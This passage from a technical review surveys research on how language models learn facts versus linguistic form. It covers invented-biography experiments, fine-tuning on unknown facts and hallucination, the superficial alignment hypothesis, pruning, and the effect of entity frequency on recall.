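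After the plateau, imbalance slows learning because the model takes longest to learn the people it sees least. The best value of α therefore depended on the length of training and the size of the population. Training on a subset of the people first and then on all of them worked better than any fixed distribution. With 128,000 people, this schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained only on 83,000 people learned them almost perfectly, but they made up only 63.3% of the full population.

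### Overconfidence about unseen people

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. The ideal response to an unknown name is to predict the overall frequencies, which gives the baseline loss. The model did this during the plateau. Once it began to learn facts about the people in its training data, its loss on unseen people rose above the baseline, which means it was confident in wrong answers.

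Suppose a model gives one university a probability of 50% and divides the rest evenly among the other 199. If its choice of university has nothing to do with the person, the average loss is about 8.6 bits, roughly one bit more than if it had given all 200 the same probability.

These errors come from a model whose probabilities are wrong, unlike the errors in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. Ordinary training does not correct those probabilities, because the unseen names never occur in the training text. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had learned, so its confidence partly indicated which answers were invented. Zucchet and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

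### Adding new people by fine-tuning

They then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people only. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model did learn about the new people with longer fine-tuning. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

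The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the model seems to have kept its recall mechanism but lost the facts it had stored. A toy network with one hidden layer and no attention behaved similarly, which also suggests that the loss occurred in the feed-forward layers.

Fine-tuning the model on people already in its training data did not have this effect. In one run, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest, and the model got about 50% of the facts about the rarer people right. Further training on those people raised this to nearly 70%. Full-size models may behave differently, and most of these experiments used a single run per setting.

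### Stored but not retrievable

Zucchet and colleagues adapted their biographies from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which studied whether a model that has memorized a biography can answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of these people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. Fine-tuning taught the question format, but the test answers had to come from pretraining.

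When each person had a single biography, the model reproduced it almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Models several times larger, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, also failed. The exception was birth dates, which always came directly after the name and were answered correctly 33% of the time.

Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wordings and shuffled sentences. Each change also raised accuracy on its own, to 41% with five wordings in a fixed order and to 70% with the same sentences in five different orders.

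To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tried to read each attribute at several points in the biography using probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. In the single-biography model, a probe's accuracy for the employer was only 2% until the word just before it, where it rose to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding text (this birth date, this city, this university) and hardly at all to the name. A question contains only the name, so the model doesn't recall the employer. In the model trained on varied biographies, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them had appeared.

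If Henrike Vasslund's entry appears in the training data in only one wording, nothing in training pushes the model to learn her birthplace separately from the sentence that states it. The model could therefore recite the entry and still fail to answer where she was born.

Other text can partly make up for the missing variety. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Giving a group of "celebrities" varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this partly to a shorter plateau. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that adding background and prerequisite knowledge during continued training of OLMo-2 7B helped about as much as adding the same amount of paraphrase.

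### Syntax and facts in natural text

Models trained on natural text learn form and facts in a similar order, though researchers can't control what the text contains. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compares versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, trained on 1 million to 1 billion words. The models needed between 10 and 100 million words to encode most of the syntactic and semantic features tested, but far more for commonsense knowledge and other skills. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner, 2021) reports that training on more text does not improve a model's handling of every kind of syntax.

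Other researchers test checkpoints, copies of one model saved at different points in training. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), RoBERTa's results peaked early on syntactic tasks but kept improving on tasks such as recognizing names and working out who did what to whom.

More recent work mostly uses the OLMo models, whose developers publish their data and checkpoints. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP, a test of 67 grammatical phenomena, within 25 billion training tokens. It needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on questions about people with false beliefs. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a model began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens, but its scores on mathematics and world-knowledge tests did not jump in that range. Those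 tests also require reasoning, so a late improvement does not necessarily mean that the model learned the facts late.

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tested factual recall more directly at 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. Fairly early in training, the model had the correct name among its ten most likely answers but still had to learn to rank it first. Similarly, with the invented biographies, the model learned the plausible candidates before the right one.

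Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used eight otherwise identical models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year, to find the questions whose likelihood varied most between years. Early in training, six other models did about equally well on variable and stable questions. By the end, they did better on the variable ones in 34 of 36 comparisons, by 7.3 percentage points on average. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the gap to between 1.4 and 3.7 points, depending on the method. The result suggests that models acquire different kinds of knowledge at different times, but variation between years does not measure how often a fact appears.

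A model's loss can fall without the model learning more facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of several models on new documents. Factual accuracy often peaked after a few passes through the documents (in one case at 49% after the second pass) and then fell, even though the models kept getting better at predicting the text.

### Shortcuts before facts

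In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what a language model does before it can use the relevant facts. They asked it questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict its answers from how often each name had appeared in training so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values.

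At the earliest available checkpoint of OLMo-2 32B, after 9 billion tokens, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Later the model tended to choose by position, and on some tasks it eventually followed the true values. For the areas of countries, this took about 400 billion tokens in the 32B model and a trillion in the 13B model, and it never happened in the 1B and 7B models.

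Comparing two facts is harder than recalling one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that models that retrieve stored facts well still struggle to use them for very simple classification. The late success may therefore reflect the difficulty of comparing areas more than when the model stored them.

Chan and colleagues also trained models with 163 million weights so they could change the training data. When they made all countries about equally frequent, in both the natural text and the added comparison examples, the frequency shortcut nearly disappeared and the models learned to compare correctly sooner. This required selecting different documents, which may also have changed the topics.

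They cite Zucchet and colleagues as finding that balanced data shorten the plateau, but in that study balanced data lengthened it. Both sets of results can still be right, because a comparison may involve two rare countries, and Zucchet and colleagues also found that equal frequencies are best for learning rare people once the plateau is over.

### Removing weights

If facts take up more of a network than language skill does, shrinking the network should damage facts first. Jin, Clement and colleagues tested this in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) by pruning, which deletes the weights that matter least to a layer's output. They looked for the largest share of weights they could delete while keeping the relative loss of accuracy within 5%.

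Models could lose 30% to 40% of their weights and still answer trivia questions from memory. They could lose 50% to 60% when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and 70% when the passage contradicted what they had learned. They could lose 60% to 70% and still learn an artificial classification rule from 32 examples. Smaller models trained separately showed the same contrast. In one model, deleting 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced recall by 14% more than deleting 60% of the attention weights, but the two kinds of weights mattered about equally for learning the artificial rule.

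Jin and colleagues suggest that storage has to grow with the number of independent facts, while one compact mechanism can handle many tasks that rely on the prompt. They did not test grammar or the quality of free writing. A model has to understand some English to find an answer in a passage, but it can copy a name from it without being able to write a good paragraph.

### Language models without names

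In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (July 2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning facts. Before pretraining, they used software to find names of people, places, organizations, works and similar entities, and replaced each with a placeholder. Vasslund's entry might begin "PERSON184 (14 March 1887 – 2 November 1951)" and give her birthplace as "GPE131", where GPE stands for a country, city or state. Each placeholder refers to the same entity throughout a document, which keeps the text coherent, but it can refer to different entities in different documents. They left dates and numbers in. The software missed 10% to 13% of the names.

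Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion weights on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. The two models in a pair differed only in whether their training text contained names. On questions without supporting text, the largest ordinary model scored about 40% and its counterpart 2% to 4%. This comparison is partly unfair because the procedure also removes names from the test questions, which makes some unanswerable, such as where PERSON184 was born. However, they list the same low average (2.9%, against 34.1% for the ordinary model) for a version of the test that kept the names. Recall also fell as they replaced more of the detected names in training, to 20.9% with half replaced and 9.0% with three quarters.

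The models without names could still comprehend language. On SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks, the 1-billion-weight model without names averaged 65.8, slightly above its counterpart's 64.4, though it was 2.4 points worse at distinguishing word senses. When the prompt supplied the relevant text, the models without names answered more questions correctly than the ordinary ones did. All of these models had extra training on each task.

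The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn to understand English without learning many facts about named things. It is weaker evidence about fluent writing, because SuperGLUE does not measure how well a model writes and the two models' losses are not directly comparable. The model without names had a much higher final loss (2.26 against 0.95 on held-out text in one pair), but the models were predicting different text, and an arbitrary placeholder is harder to predict than a familiar name.

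### Separate learning or unequal frequency

In Zucchet and colleagues' standard set-up, each template appeared about 82,000 times and each person about 32 times. A single learner that picks up common patterns first would learn the templates long before the people. The Syntax-Knowledge model predicts the same order, so the result fits both explanations. The checkpoint studies have the same weakness, since web text contains far more examples of subject–verb agreement than of anyone's birthplace. *Knowledgeless Language Models* also fits both explanations, because any learner will lack facts that its training text leaves out.

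Experiments that change the frequencies are more informative. The plateau lengthened as each person appeared less often in the training data, and the frequency shortcut weakened when Chan and colleagues made the frequencies more even. Both results favour the explanation that a single learner encounters form and facts at unequal frequencies, at least as an account of when each is learned.

Frequency explains only part of this. Borrowed attention patterns removed the plateau even though the data stayed the same, and 1,350 passes through a single biography did not make its facts retrievable. Recall also requires varied examples and a mechanism that takes time to form. Ordinary text provides much more of that variety for form than for facts. Thousands of biographies repeat one layout with different names and dates, so a model can learn what belongs to the layout, but few texts restate Vasslund's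 birthplace in different words.

The fine-tuning and pruning results suggest that stored facts depend more on feed-forward layers than on attention. This separates facts from the mechanism that retrieves them, but not from form. Neither study tested whether the same feed-forward layers also store wording and layout.

A better test would compare forms and facts that appear equally often in the training data. Researchers could add a template that appears in only 32 biographies and see whether a model learns it as slowly as it learns a person who appears 32 times. For natural text, *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) provides models of up to 1 billion weights, with frequent checkpoints and a training corpus with 400 million marked mentions of more than 7 million entities. Researchers could use these to compare when models learn rare names and equally rare grammatical constructions.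 If models learned the constructions much earlier, unequal frequency could not be the reason.

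## Fine-tuning experiments: learning a style of answer without the facts

Fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned grammar, genres and many facts, so researchers can choose what the extra training adds. They have used it to teach models a style of answer without the facts behind it, and to test what happens when the training answers contain facts the model lacks.

### One sentence pattern per subject

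In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models link *syntactic templates*, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech, to subject areas. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a collection of facts based on Wikipedia and sorted them by relation, such as country, capital or genre. They wrote the training sentences for each relation in a single template. The one for countries was "[Subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [Object]". They kept the wording vague because a phrase like "is located in" would reveal the relation.

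They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 21,606 such examples, then had the models supply the missing object in five kinds of prompt. The table illustrates each kind with a simpler question about Paris. The scores are ranges across the three instruction-tuned models, given first for the relation's own template and then for a template from another area.

| Prompt | Illustration | Own template | Another area's template |
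|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference to accuracy, but using a template from another area lowered it by about 0.4 to 0.6 in the exact, synonym and antonym conditions. The base versions of the models gave similar results.

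The disfluent prompts limit what we can conclude from this. They keep the sequence of parts of speech but fill it with random words, and no model completed more than 28% of them correctly. If the sequence alone triggered the answer, these scores would be about as high as those for the antonym prompts. The models must also have relied on particular words, or on the prompt resembling normal English. Shaib and colleagues' criteria for reliance on syntax include high accuracy on both disfluent and antonym prompts. The antonym prompts are also an imperfect test. The country sentence became "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", and a place that lacks a detachment from France is arguably connected to it.

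The drop under another area's template may come from ambiguous prompts rather than a loss of facts. The wording was so vague that the template was the only clue to which relation a sentence was about. In one case a model received "United Kingdom" in the country template and wrote "England". The expected answer was "London", because the pair came from the list of capitals, but nothing in the sentence indicated that the answer should be a capital. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the form of a prompt guides what kind of answer a model gives, and weaker evidence that form overrides the facts a model has learned.

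Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data with a fixed set of prompt templates for each task. One task was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. With synonym prompts, changing the template lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B, from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, while Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 0.33. Part of this gap comes from the method, which counted a template as belonging to an example's own area if the model had answered correctly with it, and as foreign if it had not. Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these data, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. Labelling a tweet also requires little stored knowledge.

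### Imitating a stronger model

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations and answers that people had shared online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

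The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but every point in its list was wrong.

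The fall from 20 to 15 may overstate the loss of knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, and a model trained on conversations may put the right name inside a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational training data conflicts with the test. When they trained the same model on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test, its score rose to 27. So few examples can't have added much general knowledge, so the model probably became better at producing facts it already had. Using larger base models also raised the scores, but training on more conversations did not.

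### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same month, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed a general version of this idea, called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment, the paper's word for post-training, mostly teaches it which formats to use with people.

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of answer, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, then tested it on 300 new prompts. Crowdworkers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. The researchers examined 50 answers themselves and rated half of them excellent, while six failed to do what the prompt asked. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data greatly improved the model's conversations.

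These results are good evidence that a pretrained model needs little fine-tuning to learn form. They don't establish much about knowledge, because neither measure counted factual errors, and Gudibande and colleagues found that crowdworkers often miss such errors in well-written answers.

Critics focused on the claim about abilities. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that superficial changes to a base model accounted for much of the effect of alignment but fell short of full alignment on mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier results suggested. Other critics pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond 1,000 examples.

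Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of this disagreement to undefined terms like "knowledge". They replace these with a measure of program length. Let θ be a pretrained model, *T* a task and δ a target score. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

> *C*(*T*_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on *T*

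The hypothesis says that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest possible length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Its length includes any examples, weight changes or prompts it uses to adapt the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could get strong results on some of these tasks from models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Reaching the best performance with only a base model often took megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training reduced this by several orders of magnitude, so it makes the model's existing abilities much easier to use even if it adds little knowledge.

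None of these tasks tests recall of obscure facts, and 151 kilobytes can store only a limited number of those. At 8.5 bits per birthday, it could hold at most about 140,000 birthdays, not counting the names they belong to.

### Training on facts the model lacks

Developers usually fine-tune a model on answers written by people or other models, and some of these answers contain facts that it never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such facts on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first put each question to the base model up to 170 times, using ten sets of example questions and answers. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. When asked where Benedict is, for example, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct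 answer, Hubbard County. By this test, 36% of the facts were unknown.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0% after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By the fiftieth pass it had fitted them all, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Leaving out the unknown examples hardly changed the peak but prevented most of the decline.

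Across all the datasets, a simple formula predicted accuracy on new questions fairly well (R² = 0.86):

> accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and fitted) − 8.3 × (share unknown and fitted)

Both shares are fractions of the whole dataset, so fitting an unknown fact hurt about as much as fitting a known one helped. The same pattern held for types of question absent from the training data, though the coefficients were less than half as large. Training on unknown facts about where places are could thus lead to errors about who founded a company.

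The results partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis. The slow learning of new facts fits the view that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. But the choice of training facts mattered even when the format stayed the same. On facts that the base model got right only sometimes, accuracy was 69.9% after training on other facts of that kind, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right. Fine-tuning therefore improved the model's use of its knowledge as well as its style.

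Gekhman and colleagues tested one model and only short answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In their main example, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. When they trained the model only on known facts, accuracy did not fall this way.

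### Guesses that follow the training examples

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what a model produces when it doesn't know the answer. They hypothesized that during fine-tuning a model learns one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions. The guess is whatever distribution of answers gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples when the model ignores the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, the guess is the mix of answers in those examples.

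In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, they were spread evenly for familiar questions but split equally between B and C for unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

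In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models on trivia questions with written answers. One model saw only true answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For a second model, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. A control model saw "I don't know" equally often, but on randomly chosen questions, and it declined to answer familiar questions about as often as unfamiliar ones. To learn when to admit ignorance, a model therefore needs training examples that pair "I don't know" with questions it doesn't know the answer to.

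The hypothesis covers questions about which the model has no information. Kang and colleagues leave open how models answer when they have a little information, as they often do in practice.

### How training could teach a model to guess

Gudibande and colleagues credit John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg with an explanation that predates most of these experiments. Suppose a model has never processed any text about Henrike Vasslund, and a developer fine-tunes it to answer "Gävle" when asked where she was born. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to that answer. It is high at first, and training can lower it in two ways. The model can store the fact, which helps with this question only. It can also become more likely to name a Swedish town when asked about an unfamiliar Swedish person, which helps slightly with many questions. This tendency carries over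 to people who were not in the training data, so the model learns to answer like the person who wrote "Gävle", but without that person's knowledge.

Kang and colleagues' control model supports this explanation, because changing which questions had "I don't know" as their answer changed how the model answered unfamiliar questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a study of invented people by Dang, Hu and colleagues, also supports it. They gave a Qwen model biographies of some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as university and year of death. When every training question about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on known people fell by more than half for that attribute and by less for the others. A few unknown examples reduced accuracy much more if the training data contained no known examples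 for the same attribute. This is what we would expect if the model learns to guess on a particular type of question.

Dang and colleagues also found that errors spread mainly through shared wording. When they trained a model on one reasoning task about unknown people, its accuracy fell by 25.6 points on that task, by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. At the same time, the model paid less attention to the person's name and more to the rest of the prompt. Like Shaib and colleagues' results, this suggests that the form of a question can determine the kind of answer a model gives, in this case at the expense of the name that the right answer depends on.

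Kaplan and colleagues present the main evidence against the explanation that unsupported answers simply teach a model to guess. If that were true, the names in the training questions should not matter. The researchers fine-tuned models to assign invented places to real countries. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both sets completely. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones, but by no more than 4 points when they were codes. With 10,000 places, replacing one or two parts of each name with pieces of code led to drops between those for realistic names and full codes.

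They attribute this to interference between stored facts. If a model stores facts by linking an internal representation *k* of each subject to its answer, learning a new fact changes the score of an answer *y* for an old subject by approximately

> learning rate × ⟨*u*_y, *u*_a − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*_new, *k*_old⟩

Here *u*_y and *u*_a are the output directions for *y* and for the new fact's answer, and *ū* is the average direction under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. The model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. A code overlaps less with Milan, so learning the same fact about a code has less of this effect.

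This is strong evidence about facts the model used to know, but it doesn't settle what happens with facts it never knew. Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, whereas Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is about unfamiliar questions. A model may also learn to guess only when a prompt contains a code, which would leave its answers about real cities unaffected. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train one model on unsupported answers about codes and another on the same number about realistic names, then ask both about real but obscure places. If the two models guessed equally often, and no more often than a model trained only on known facts, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

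A model can guess even without being fine-tuned on unsupported answers. PaLM 2-S produced wrong locations for Benedict before any fine-tuning. After Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on facts it knew well, it correctly answered 0.6% of the questions about facts it didn't know, and that training had not shown it how to decline. Fine-tuning on unknown facts can strengthen a tendency to guess that pretraining has already produced, but removing those facts does not teach a model to say when it doesn't know.

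### Remedies

The simplest remedies are to stop training early and to leave facts the model lacks out of the training data. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took the second approach with Llama 3, choosing examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining. Such filtering is harder for long answers, where one sentence can mix facts the model has learned with facts it hasn't.

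Relabelling unknown examples as "I don't know" also reduces wrong answers, but it reduces right ones too. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the model trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57.0% to about 22%, and right ones fell from 43.0% to about 36%. The same trade-off appears in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, who argue that models have become more accurate on simple factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing which facts they lack.

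Dang and colleagues saved some known facts for the end of training. When these made up the last 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same examples shuffled together. The late examples also improved accuracy on attributes they did not cover, so the benefit went beyond reinforcing particular facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried updating only the attention weights or only the feed-forward layers. When they updated only the attention weights, the model learned the question-and-answer format almost perfectly, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts. It kept 93.1% on well-known facts outside the training data, but learned only 1% of the new facts. Updating only the feed-forward layers taught it both the format and the new facts, but did as much damage as ordinary training. A pretrained model can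 therefore learn a format while learning almost no new facts. This does not prove that format and facts are stored separately, because the feed-forward layers could learn the format too, and short answers to questions are a very simple form.

The other method, self-distillation, is for cases where the model should learn new facts. It first trains the model on known facts for one pass and saves a copy. The rest of the training penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, ordinary fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, while self-distillation lowered it by 1.7 and produced answers with slightly better ratings.

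For long texts, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model that scored facts. Reward models can also be unreliable on unfamiliar claims, and one that scores them too high encourages the language model to invent facts. They therefore trained theirs on text from the same base model, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false and so had low scores. In biographies, 64% of the resulting model's claims were true, compared with 47% after ordinary fine-tuning and 53% with a standard reward model. The improvement often came from giving less detail. When asked about the obscure programme *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy, while the new one wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

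## Errors by how often an entity appears in training text

In the experiments with invented biographies, models learned about people who appeared often in the training text before those who appeared rarely, and gave confident wrong answers about people who never appeared. To look for the same pattern in a full-size model, which trains on text that nobody designed, researchers must first estimate how often each fact occurs in that text. They can then compare these estimates with the model's accuracy on questions about those facts.

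### Estimating frequency

The most direct way to measure how often an entity appears is to count the documents that mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to mark the people, places and other named things in five public text collections. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Marking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

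A document can mention both names without giving the birthplace, as one about Dante's exile from Florence might. When Kandpal and colleagues read one document containing both names for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. The count also doesn't distinguish pages that assert a claim from pages that deny it, or ten different pages from ten copies of one page. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that ten different pages would help a model much more than ten copies.

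Anyone can count the relevant documents in the training text of open models such as OLMo. Most commercial developers keep their training text secret, so researchers have to assume that public collections resemble it. The public collections resemble each other. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each collection, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. But these collections are several years old and consist largely of web pages, while a recent commercial model may be trained on much else.

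*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses Wikipedia page views instead of counting names over billions of tokens, which takes a great deal of computation and can give noisy results. But page views measure how many people look something up rather than how many write about it, and a person in the news can gain views after a model's training text was complete.

Page views also measure the popularity of a person, not of any particular fact about them. Kandpal and colleagues tested a similar shortcut by counting the documents that mention a question's subject, whether or not they also mention the answer. This count correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A person's fame is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can recall an obscure fact about them.

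### Document counts and a retraining experiment

Kandpal and colleagues tested models with up to 176 billion weights on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant training documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that human raters did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents. The raters could read a text containing the answer, so this result alone is little evidence about recall. But when the researchers gave GPT-Neo models the relevant Wikipedia paragraph, the models also did better on the rarer questions. Evidently they could understand such questions and write a suitable answer once they had the fact.

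Kandpal and colleagues tested whether relevant documents cause the accuracy by retraining a model without them. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a collection of web text. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency range, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained the same kind of model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that had many relevant documents. The difference was small for questions that had few, because the first model had mostly failed on those too.

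The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but this does not separate the effect of the deletions from the effect of shorter training. Comparing both models on questions whose documents remained would have separated them. Shorter training is still unlikely to explain a large drop, since the researchers expect even five times more data to bring only small gains. The experiment is good evidence that a model needs documents about a fact to recall it. It does not measure what happens when a fact goes from 10 documents to 100, because each question lost all its documents.

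Larger models were more accurate at every frequency. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extend that line to estimate that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people who can read the source text, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. The larger figure is over five million times the size of the largest model they measured, so it mainly shows how slowly accuracy on rare facts rose with model size in 2022, and is not a forecast for models with different training data and methods.

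### PopQA

Popular subjects often dominate existing sets of factual questions, including Natural Questions, so Mallen and colleagues built PopQA to cover obscure ones better. They drew about 14,000 facts of 16 types from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into a question using a fixed template for its type. They tested ten models and counted an answer as right if it contained the correct name.

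GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and accuracy rose with the popularity of the subject for almost every type of question. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3 and only about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion weights. In these models, greater size improved accuracy mostly on subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion weights got 15% and 16% right, and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%.

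Some of those right answers were probably guesses. Models did well on questions about which country something is in, regardless of its popularity, and a name often suggests the country. On questions about colour, they often answered "red", the most common answer in that category. Accuracy correlated much more strongly with popularity on questions about authors and film directors, where a name offers few clues.

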